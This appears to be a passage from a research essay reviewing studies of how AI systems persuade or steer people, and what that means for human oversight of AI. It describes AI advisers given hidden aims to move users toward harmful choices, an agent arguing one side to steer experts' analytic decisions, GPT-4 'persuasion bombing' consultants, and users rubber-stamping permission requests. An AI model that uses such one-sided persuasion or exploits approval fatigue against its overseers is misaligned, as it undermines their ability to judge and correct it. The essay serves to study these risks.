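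Most of the damage remained, even though following the AI was now expensive. The payment rule and the figures in the table imply that people who saw the AI's answers lost an average of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for people who did not. The 39-cent loss is roughly equal to the 30 pence participants earned for taking part.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. They are right that delegating to this AI was a mistake, but it could still have seemed sensible to the participants, who had no feedback on the AI's accuracy. The participants knew that chatbots answer most factual questions well, and the researchers had built this one into the survey, which may have looked like an endorsement. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to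 the same degree when the AI is usually right.

An earlier paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), used questions that people could work out for themselves. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong but a little thought gives the right one. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI's answers were correct. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate and more confident, even after errors, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the pattern.

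Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny and let it override both their intuition and their reasoning. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave consider AI a third system of thought, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and reasoning. Short puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad theory. The experiments do show that people who are able to find the answer don't always look for it. They can't show that everyone who skipped the work was foolish, since someone whose AI normally solves such puzzles has a fair reason to accept its answer.

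In the film studies a brief AI answer nearly always prevailed, while in the bare-statement condition of Jones and colleagues it swayed one person in six. Differences in the questions, the model and the use of recorded answers may explain part of this gap, but the most likely reason is how confident people were beforehand. Without an AI, the film participants rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100, while the students in the Jones study had rated theirs at 95%. Plain assertion seems to be much more persuasive when people have no firm view than when it contradicts a settled one, such as that of a manager who has already read the test log.

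### Stated certainty and well-timed silence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 members of the public assessed eight factual claims with the help of an AI that gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time even when it was below 50%. Each claim came with its own percentage, so the gap between these rates may partly reflect differences between the claims.

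A third of the participants received only the verdict and the percentage. The others also got written reasons, either for the verdict or for the AI's uncertainty about it. When the AI was wrong, people with the bare verdict used it 35.5% of the time, people with reasons for the verdict 39.5%, and people with reasons for the uncertainty 32.1%. The study found no reliable difference between the groups. So in this setting a plain assertion did about as well as an explained one, unlike in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants couldn't get answers to their objections from a fixed paragraph, as they could in a conversation, and here they all had two documents of evidence one click away. The explanations did reduce how much people checked. In the bare-verdict group, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given reasons.

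Participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence was so close at hand and almost everyone looked at some of it. They were in an unusually good position to check, since they were told that their job was to judge whether the AI could be relied on and had up to five minutes per claim.

An AI's advice can also be more persuasive if the AI sometimes withholds it. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight decisions. One group got AI advice on all eight. The other group was told that the AI would speak when its input was likely to help, and the AI then withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got the same advice. Among those who rated their own financial skill highest, occasional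 silence raised the switching rate from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance.

The AI was silent at random, so its silences carried no information about the quality of the advice it did give. Yet the people most inclined to discount the AI followed it more when it was sometimes silent. The researchers again suggest that this is because weighing advice takes effort, which the silences reduced. If they are right, this design would make bad advisers easier to listen to as well as good ones.

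The experiment also comes closer to a judgment call than the others do. Each scenario had two sound options, and on the last two decisions the AI always recommended a sound option that the participant had not chosen. The advice improved on the choices of participants who had started with a poor option, while those who had already chosen well could switch without either choice being an error. When the AI neither abstained nor claimed expertise, people switched nearly three times in four, though it gave reasons for its advice rather than merely asserting it.

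### From participants to overseers

None of these experiments studied people whose job is to supervise an AI. Jones and colleagues used psychology students in three of their four experiments and paid nobody for accuracy. Participants in the film studies could win or lose at most 60 cents. No participant had to sign a decision or explain it to a superior. Professionals have more to lose, which would probably make them more careful, since even 10 cents a question had that effect on participants.

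Overseers also tend to know the subject, which may help less than one would expect. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated their knowledge of a field more highly did better on its questions but were no harder to talk out of their answers. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were more resistant. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts switched about half as often as other people when the AI always gave advice, even though the advice was sound. Self-assessment by students and online participants is a weak measure of professional skill, so trials with working professionals are a better guide.

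The film trivia and physics puzzles were so hard that many people had no firm view and were easy to sway. This is a less serious objection than it first appears, because oversight may be fairly similar. People use AI systems most where their own knowledge runs out, and an overseer who delegates a week of work to an AI begins the review knowing less about it than the AI does. The experiments were less like oversight in length, since a few rounds in one sitting can't reproduce months of mostly good advice. The fourth experiment suggests that such a record would make people more willing to follow the AI, if only because nothing had gone wrong.

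The largest difference is that an overseer can check the AI's answers and has a duty to. Jones and colleagues told students not to look anything up, and excluded those who admitted doing so. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let participants look things up. The 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. The page had a search button, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted a non-AI source on every question and 63 never did. Trust in chatbots predicted who would check, but whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on checking.

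Looking at ordinary websites did not reliably make answers more accurate either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions for which search results are misleading. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy. People agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it gave the same answers in a warm manner, with emojis and friendly phrases.

A professional duty to check answers could lead many of those 63 people to do so. But it would not help them decide which answers to suspect, and when a review queue is too long to verify in full, the share of wrong answers they catch depends on which ones they choose to check.

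## How much argument and manipulation add to a plain statement

Argument, tailoring and manipulation all take more ability than a plain assertion, and several experiments indicate roughly how much that extra ability adds to persuasion.

### A hidden aim, with and without manipulation tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing manipulation directly. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every situation had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful in some way, such as a cheap product whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and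 rated them again.

All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One simply tried to help. Another had the hidden aim of moving the person toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Adviser | Moved to a harmful option, purchases | Moved to a harmful option, personal problems | Called the adviser helpful, purchases | Called the adviser helpful, personal problems |
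|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The advisers' hidden aim made a large difference, and adding persuasive tactics changed almost nothing. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. They shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. The exact size depends on the analysis, but the effect is large in every version. The abstract of the paper's preprint puts the neutral adviser's figure for purchases at 35.8%, and PNAS published the final version in September 2026.

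The study had no group without an adviser, so it can compare the misaligned advisers only with a neutral one. That matters because the neutral adviser helped some people. In the purchase scenarios, 31.7% of choices moved to the best option after people talked with the neutral adviser, compared with about 5% for either misaligned adviser. Someone who trusts a misaligned adviser is harmed and also loses the help an honest one would have given.

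Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation by AI could become widespread because it needs no sophisticated tactics. But their result is weak evidence that tactics add nothing. Each percentage for harmful shifts is based on roughly 117 choices by 39 people. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference between the two misaligned advisers is about 13 percentage points either way, and the true margin is wider because each person made three of the choices. The participants' ratings were also less consistent than their choices. Compared with the neutral adviser, the adviser with tactics raised ratings of its favoured product by 0.68 standard deviations, and the one without raised them by 0.48. For personal problems, the adviser without tactics had the larger effect, at 0.56 compared with 0.34.

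The choices were also easy to influence. Participants would not have to use the fitness tracker they chose, and the researchers had left out brand names so that nobody would start with a favourite.

The biggest difficulty is that the adviser without the list was already a skilled persuader. It had the participant's personality scores, argued at length, and could choose its own approach. GPT-4o's training data presumably included most well-known persuasion techniques, so a list of them may have added little. The experiment therefore shows that a hidden aim was enough to bring out the model's persuasive ability, but not that the model could have succeeded without that ability, because no adviser in the study only named an option.

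Tactics may even make people more suspicious of the adviser. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of people whose adviser had only a hidden aim volunteered that it seemed to have ulterior motives, compared with 28.9% of those whose adviser also had tactics. The difference is about six people and could be chance, but it fits the common experience of noticing a hard sell. Still, at least three-quarters of the people in every misaligned group called their adviser helpful, so an overseer's satisfaction with an AI is a poor sign that its advice is sound.

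### More argument, delivered faster

In the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, greater skill clearly made a difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether the persuader was human or AI.

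The debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

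| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else | AI's lead over this persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
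| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 points | 4.2 points |
| AI without those limits | about 14 points | |

The table shows roughly how much persuasive skill adds. An unprepared member of the public shifted people by nearly 5 points. A debater with years of training and a day of research added less than 4 points to that, and coaching added perhaps one more, though that gain could be chance. The unrestricted AI added about another 4. Small average shifts can still change decisions when people start near the middle of the scale. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

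Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it supplied. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims statistically accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the 13 groups in the first two experiments.

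The number of checkable claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasion. Judging by the paper's figures, coaching took the debaters from about three such claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but moved people no further. The researchers also never assigned the number of claims at random, so it varied along with other things. But the experiment rules out some more mysterious accounts of AI persuasion, because removing the AI's advantages in speed and length was enough to bring it down to the level of a very good human.

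True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

A misaligned AI might not need to make false claims. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to act is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that was very good at finding actions that suit both itself and the listener could be highly persuasive without manipulating anyone. Binder treats this as a lower bound on what future systems could do. Although this is an argument rather than a finding, it explains why a one-sided case for a release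 could work so well. Releasing the model on time usually does suit the manager, so the AI can argue for it with true evidence and leave out the downsides.

Tailoring an argument to the listener has added less persuasive power than many people feared. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reviews an earlier experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, but personalising their answers to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. The experiment tested political arguments between strangers, so it doesn't show how much persuasive power an AI would gain from working with one manager for a year and learning far more about them than a demographic profile contains.

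Simon reports that, in the same experiment, a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. A written argument, which readers could not question, therefore had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a bare statement had well under half of a conversation's effect on people who felt nearly sure of their answers. If the two results are comparable, which is doubtful because the questions were so different, much of the gain over a bare statement comes from offering any argument at all. An AI agent that attaches a page of reasons to its recommendation would already have most of what conversation can add.

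Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This is reassuring about public opinion, because an election campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they vote. It is less reassuring about oversight, because a manager who is persuaded to approve a release may not have second thoughts until the model has been on sale for months.

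### What happens when people argue back

A study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests that questioning an AI's recommendation may not expose a weak case if the AI is the only one answering. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that 72 consultants in the study used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which probed or challenged the model's suggestions.

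The model tended to defend its original answer harder the more people pushed. It first added statistics to support its conclusion. Under further pressure it apologised, praised the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". One of them, Steven Randazzo, told Walsh that people may eventually accept an answer because they have been persuaded or worn down.

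The study has clear limits. Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because only some of them tried to validate the model's output. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology in education, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor who disagreed, and nobody would think it sinister. That objection is fair, since persistence is a fault only when the answer is wrong. The researchers also recorded what the model wrote without a comparison group whose model gave way, so they can't tell how many recommendations the escalation changed.

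Newer models may behave differently, since the Redwood author found that Anthropic's recent models usually admitted to unfinished work when asked directly. But neither case involves a model with a strong reason to get its way. GPT-4 had no stake in which clothing brand the consultants chose, and it still kept producing supporting material. A misaligned AI would have a motive to do the same, and an overseer would find it hard to tell whether it was acting on that motive or just out of habit.

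Many people don't argue with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's starting view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

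Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change. Participants in pilot studies rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as fixed or said it could not really hold an opinion. But arguing also makes people recall their own reasons and look for flaws in the other side's. People who skip the argument lose this protection, though they may feel they are only saving time.

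An overseer has a better reason to argue than these participants did, because arguing can test whether a recommendation is sound even if it doesn't change the AI's mind. The consultants had such a reason and did push back. People may also defend views about their own work more energetically than views on a trivial subject like exercise times. But the experiments suggest that telling overseers a recommendation came from an AI won't by itself make them wary, and could make them less inclined to object.

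### Why so little of this appears outside the laboratory

If AI can beat champion debaters, its influence should be visible in politics by now. Linch thinks the laboratory results come from contrived situations and gives more weight to the modest effects AI persuasion seems to have had outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for such effects in the November 2026 US midterms and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, but they lost heavily and did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted.

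The election result proves little, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI also differs from a conversation with one. Tadepalli has better evidence from a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept texting for an hour or more, which comes to two or three long conversations for every thousand voters targeted.

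Tadepalli concludes that AIs can win a debate but can't make people listen. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the AI writes, whereas voters can delete the message. Simon also counts attention among several bottlenecks, but thinks changing a view someone already holds is harder than getting attention. Linch mentions an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts changed minds at a rate that would put them around the 98th percentile of human users. This exception supports the point about attention, because the people on that forum had asked for an argument.

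*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

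Kalla infers that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The result also counts against Altman's worry about subtle persuasion by a widely used model, at least where people already hold a political view. It is the best evidence so far that a model can be very able to persuade people and still have little actual influence on them.

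### Whether overseers can decline to listen

Overseers lack the voter's protection because reading the AI's reports is part of their job. Those reports are about the decision at hand, so the AI doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. In this respect, a release review is closer to the open conversation in Kalla's experiment than to the eight weeks of occasional remarks. Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that important decision-makers might be unable to avoid an AI's influence even if they tried, since it would also reach their allies, constituents and news.

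Most overseers also have no settled view to defend, whereas voters may have held an opinion on immigration or taxes for years.

A busy overseer's limited attention still restricts what an AI can achieve, but it weakens argument more than plain assertion. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues spent a quarter of an hour on one question. A manager with thirty reports to approve before lunch may give each one half a minute, and 37 factual claims are no use to an AI if the manager reads only the first line. Haste therefore removes much of the advantage of argument, but a rushed manager still reads the assertion at the top of the page and has less time to doubt it.

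An AI can also influence people through the work it does for them. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favored one side, and the writers' own opinions shifted toward it. Participants did not notice the influence, and warning them about the bias beforehand did not prevent it.

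This seems to conflict with the tiny effect of stealth persuasion over eight weeks. One likely reason is that the essay writers were working on the issue being studied, while the chatbot users encountered the policy only when it happened to come up. An official who drafts a recommendation with an AI's help is in the same position as the essay writers. The AI might then influence the official's view without arguing for anything, or even stating a claim that someone could check.

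Overseers have some protection that participants in these experiments lacked, because they can leave the chat, look at the data and ask a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. An engineer whom the overseers respect may be more persuasive than a champion debater they don't know, provided that the engineer hears about the decision in time.

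### When skill decides the outcome

Skill matters most when the overseer already disagrees. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a proposal and by 3.7 points among those who were fairly favourable. Some of that difference may arise because people who already agree can't move much further towards agreement. But the difference also fits the gap that Jones and colleagues found between a bare statement and a conversation when people felt sure of their answers.

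The effect of personal stakes is harder to judge because few experiments have included them. In the scenarios designed by Sabour and colleagues, people kept a good initial choice more often for personal problems than for purchases (29.9% versus 12.6%). The researchers suggest that people rely more on their own intuition in emotional matters. But both kinds of scenario were imaginary. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give up to £1 of their own bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. The gap between AI and canvassers was proportionally wider than on political attitudes. This suggests that skill matters more when the listener has something to lose by agreeing, though Linch doubts that results with such small sums carry over to real donations.

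Stakes can also work in the AI's favour. An overseer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to welcome a recommendation to release and may need only a respectable excuse, while one who will have to answer for a bad release has a reason to resist. The skill an AI needs therefore depends partly on whether its aim matches what the overseer already wants.

Opposing voices change the problem more than either of these. Each participant in the studies by Sabour and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues heard from one persuader and no opponent. If a safety engineer tells the manager to hold the model back while the AI recommends release, the AI has to be more persuasive than the engineer, so the relevant figure is its lead over human persuaders. The evidence suggests that a current AI would be more persuasive in a live text exchange. Much of its measured advantage might disappear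 if both sides had to submit a short statement of the same length and the engineer had a day to write it.

The engineer will argue back only if they know there is something to dispute. A long argument for releasing a model suggests that the decision is close and prompts other people to join in. A line in a morning report such as "The model passed the safety test" gives them no reason to question the decision.

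## What professionals do with an AI's recommendations and requests

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference a policy or treatment made, worked with an AI agent. On most of the choices that shaped their analysis, the practitioners picked the option that a coin flip had assigned to their agent. The trial tested what Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption, that an agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Most of the earlier experiments used students and online volunteers, who might be easier to steer than working professionals.

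### Four decisions and a coin

The practitioners worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. About 40% of the members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed Chinese press account by 新智元, reports that the board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. Each participant spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

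All 50 participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. Some may have overrated themselves, since nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience of data analysis, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account.

Each participant had to make four decisions to reach an estimate, each between two defensible options. A single choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, which could be enough for it to cross the board's threshold.

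| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or bigger producers more heavily | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare their changes over time, or compare them directly and adjust for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

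A virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached the decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

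The agent therefore argued for only one side but stopped short of manipulation. According to the researchers, quoted in KIberblick, it influenced participants by "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, and participants often didn't ask.

### Why an 86% follow rate is a 72-point effect

If the agent had no influence, participants' choices would match the coin about half the time. They matched it 86% of the time. To measure the agent's effect, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared people whose agents leaned in opposite directions:

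effect of the lean = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

Suppose people follow the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours. Then 86% choose A when the agent favours A, and 14% choose A when it favours B. The difference is 72 percentage points. For any follow rate f, the same subtraction gives

f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

and 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. If people follow the agent more readily towards one option than the other, the formula still works with the average of the two follow rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, so even the low end is a large effect.

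If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, then in 72 of every 100 decisions the person would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way. In the other 28, the person would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin matches about 14 of those by luck. Adding 72 and 14 gives the 86 matches.

The steering effect defined earlier is smaller because it compares people who have the AI's input with people who don't. Here it averages 36 points, from 50% to 86%. This holds whatever the participants would have chosen alone, because the coin favours each option equally often. The effect is close to the 39 points from a conversation in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But those students were giving up answers they felt nearly sure of, while most of the analysts had no answer to give up.

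On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. The researchers think many participants had no opinion at that stage. On 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, participants stated a preference before the agent gave its view. They switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then gave the plan to the agent. The agent wrote the code and argued for a different option on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted the recommendation in one line.

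The 60% comes from only 38 cases, so it could be well off the true rate. But the agent agreed or disagreed at random, so the gap between 60% and 6% probably does reflect its influence. The participants were also switching from one defensible choice to another, which is easier for a professional than abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one.

### The final recommendation

The agent's preference about the recommendation was also set by a coin flip, but it had much less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of participants recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. In the registered analysis, the effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. This means a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the agent's preference made no difference, which is above the conventional 5% limit. The agent also did not reliably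 get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate; that effect was 23 points, with a p-value of 0.110.

The researchers attribute this to the estimate having largely settled the matter by then. An analyst whose figures show a 6% gain, against a threshold of 3% to 4%, has little basis for recommending an end to the service, regardless of the agent's view.

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the coin flips on the four earlier decisions alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Suppose a neutral analysis gives a gain of 3.5% and each of the four choices can raise or lower it by one percentage point. An agent could then move the estimate to 7.5% by pushing every choice upwards, or to −0.5% by pushing every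 choice downwards, without saying anything about the recommendation.

The 82% figure deserves some caution because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and four coins can land in 16 ways, which leaves about three participants for each combination. Still, the mechanism is simple and would work the same way in a release decision. A manager who would question an AI's advice to release a model might accept its advice on which tests to count, how to weight them and which older model to compare the results with, and those choices could decide whether the model passes.

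### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants explained in a survey why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. No participant guessed that someone had set the agent's preferences.

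Participants who had followed the agent on all four decisions were also about as confident as those who had gone against it at least once. On a scale where 100 meant staking one's professional reputation on the recommendation, the two groups averaged 71 and 73, respectively.

新智元 overstates the results by describing them as mind control. The survey asked for reasons, and someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give that argument without naming its source. An analyst who chose yield per hectare after hearing a good case for it may understand that case well. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

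The missing mentions matter more to the next reader of the analysis. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a practitioner's response to the trial, Turner (2026) points out that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered. An executive who receives the analyst's report sees a qualified person giving sensible reasons and takes this as evidence of independent judgment. Asking the analyst how much the AI contributed might not correct that impression.

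People had trouble reporting outside influences on their judgment long before AI agents existed. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter recounts an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The asking price affected the estate agents' valuations as much as it affected undergraduates', even though the estate agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the estate agents denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

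### How far the trial's result carries

The trial covered a single task with synthetic data. Its participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. A specialist in agricultural economics might have had firmer views on how to measure productivity, and overseers often do know their field. But a reviewer of AI research may face a new kind of experiment every week, and the farming task is a reasonable stand-in for that situation.

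Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their plan after 17 participants had begun, which weakens registration's safeguard against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. The 72-point effect on the main measure is unlikely to depend on such choices, but the borderline results might.

The most important limit is that neither option was ever wrong. When two methods are equally defensible, going along with a capable colleague's preference is a good way to break the tie. So the 86% shows that an AI could influence a result considerably without asking anyone to accept a mistake. It doesn't show that analysts would follow an agent into a bad method, and it can't count as overreliance.

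An agent may steer analysts even without secret instructions to take a side. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had picked at random between two options on each of the five questions, any particular combination would have come up about 3% of the time. An ordinary agent therefore has strong preferences on questions with no right answer, and analysts who use it will tend to absorb them. Reviewers who use the same model may also agree with one another for that reason alone.

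The agent helped with the error-prone parts of the task. Eleven other practitioners did the analysis without AI, and blind reviewers found serious flaws in the method or code of six (55%), compared with three of the 50 analyses done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. According to 新智元, the eleven had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and the group was small. But a gap this wide suggests a real benefit.

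That benefit gives analysts a sound reason to trust the agent, but it also makes the agent's preferences harder to resist. Correct code isn't evidence that the agent's preference for one productivity measure is better than a random choice, and in this trial the preference was random.

### Whether expertise helps

Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably predict who would resist the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. The trial had 50 participants, and most of them followed the agent most of the time, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between veterans and beginners.

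Expertise did seem to help in a task where answers could be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who used the same AI agent to work on a data-science hiring assessment from a large American company, thinking aloud as they worked. Participants who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise in data science more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the assessment as a result.

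The study is small, and people who chose to delegate may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Its result still fits the Anthropic trial. An expert can recognise an invalid solution by comparing it with valid ones they know, but that comparison reveals no error when both options are valid. Expertise might still help an analyst notice that there is a choice and ask about the alternative, but few participants in the trial did so unprompted.

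Caution also had drawbacks for the experts in Iqbal's study. Someone who supervises an agent at work usually has a deadline, and a colleague who delegates everything will look more productive until somebody checks the results.

Records of everyday use suggest that experts get more from an agent but also have more to review. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Sessions with users rated intermediate or above achieved verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The way expertise was measured may explain part of that difference, because an AI rated each user from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected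 the user.

In the same analysis, a classifier credited people with about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The trial gives a reason to doubt the first figure. When an analyst tells the agent to weight every farm equally, this looks like the analyst's own planning decision unless a reader of the transcript notices that the agent had argued for equal weights a few minutes earlier.

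### Requests that come with no argument

Coding agents also ask their users for permission, usually without trying to persuade them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A misaligned agent in this mode would need the user's approval to run a harmful command, but would have to say very little to get it.

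Vonk (2026) reports in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, often so quickly that they seem to be clicking through more than reviewing. The figure was 93% in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which attributes it to "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough requests. The increase since March could reflect greater fatigue, but better agents would also get more approvals.

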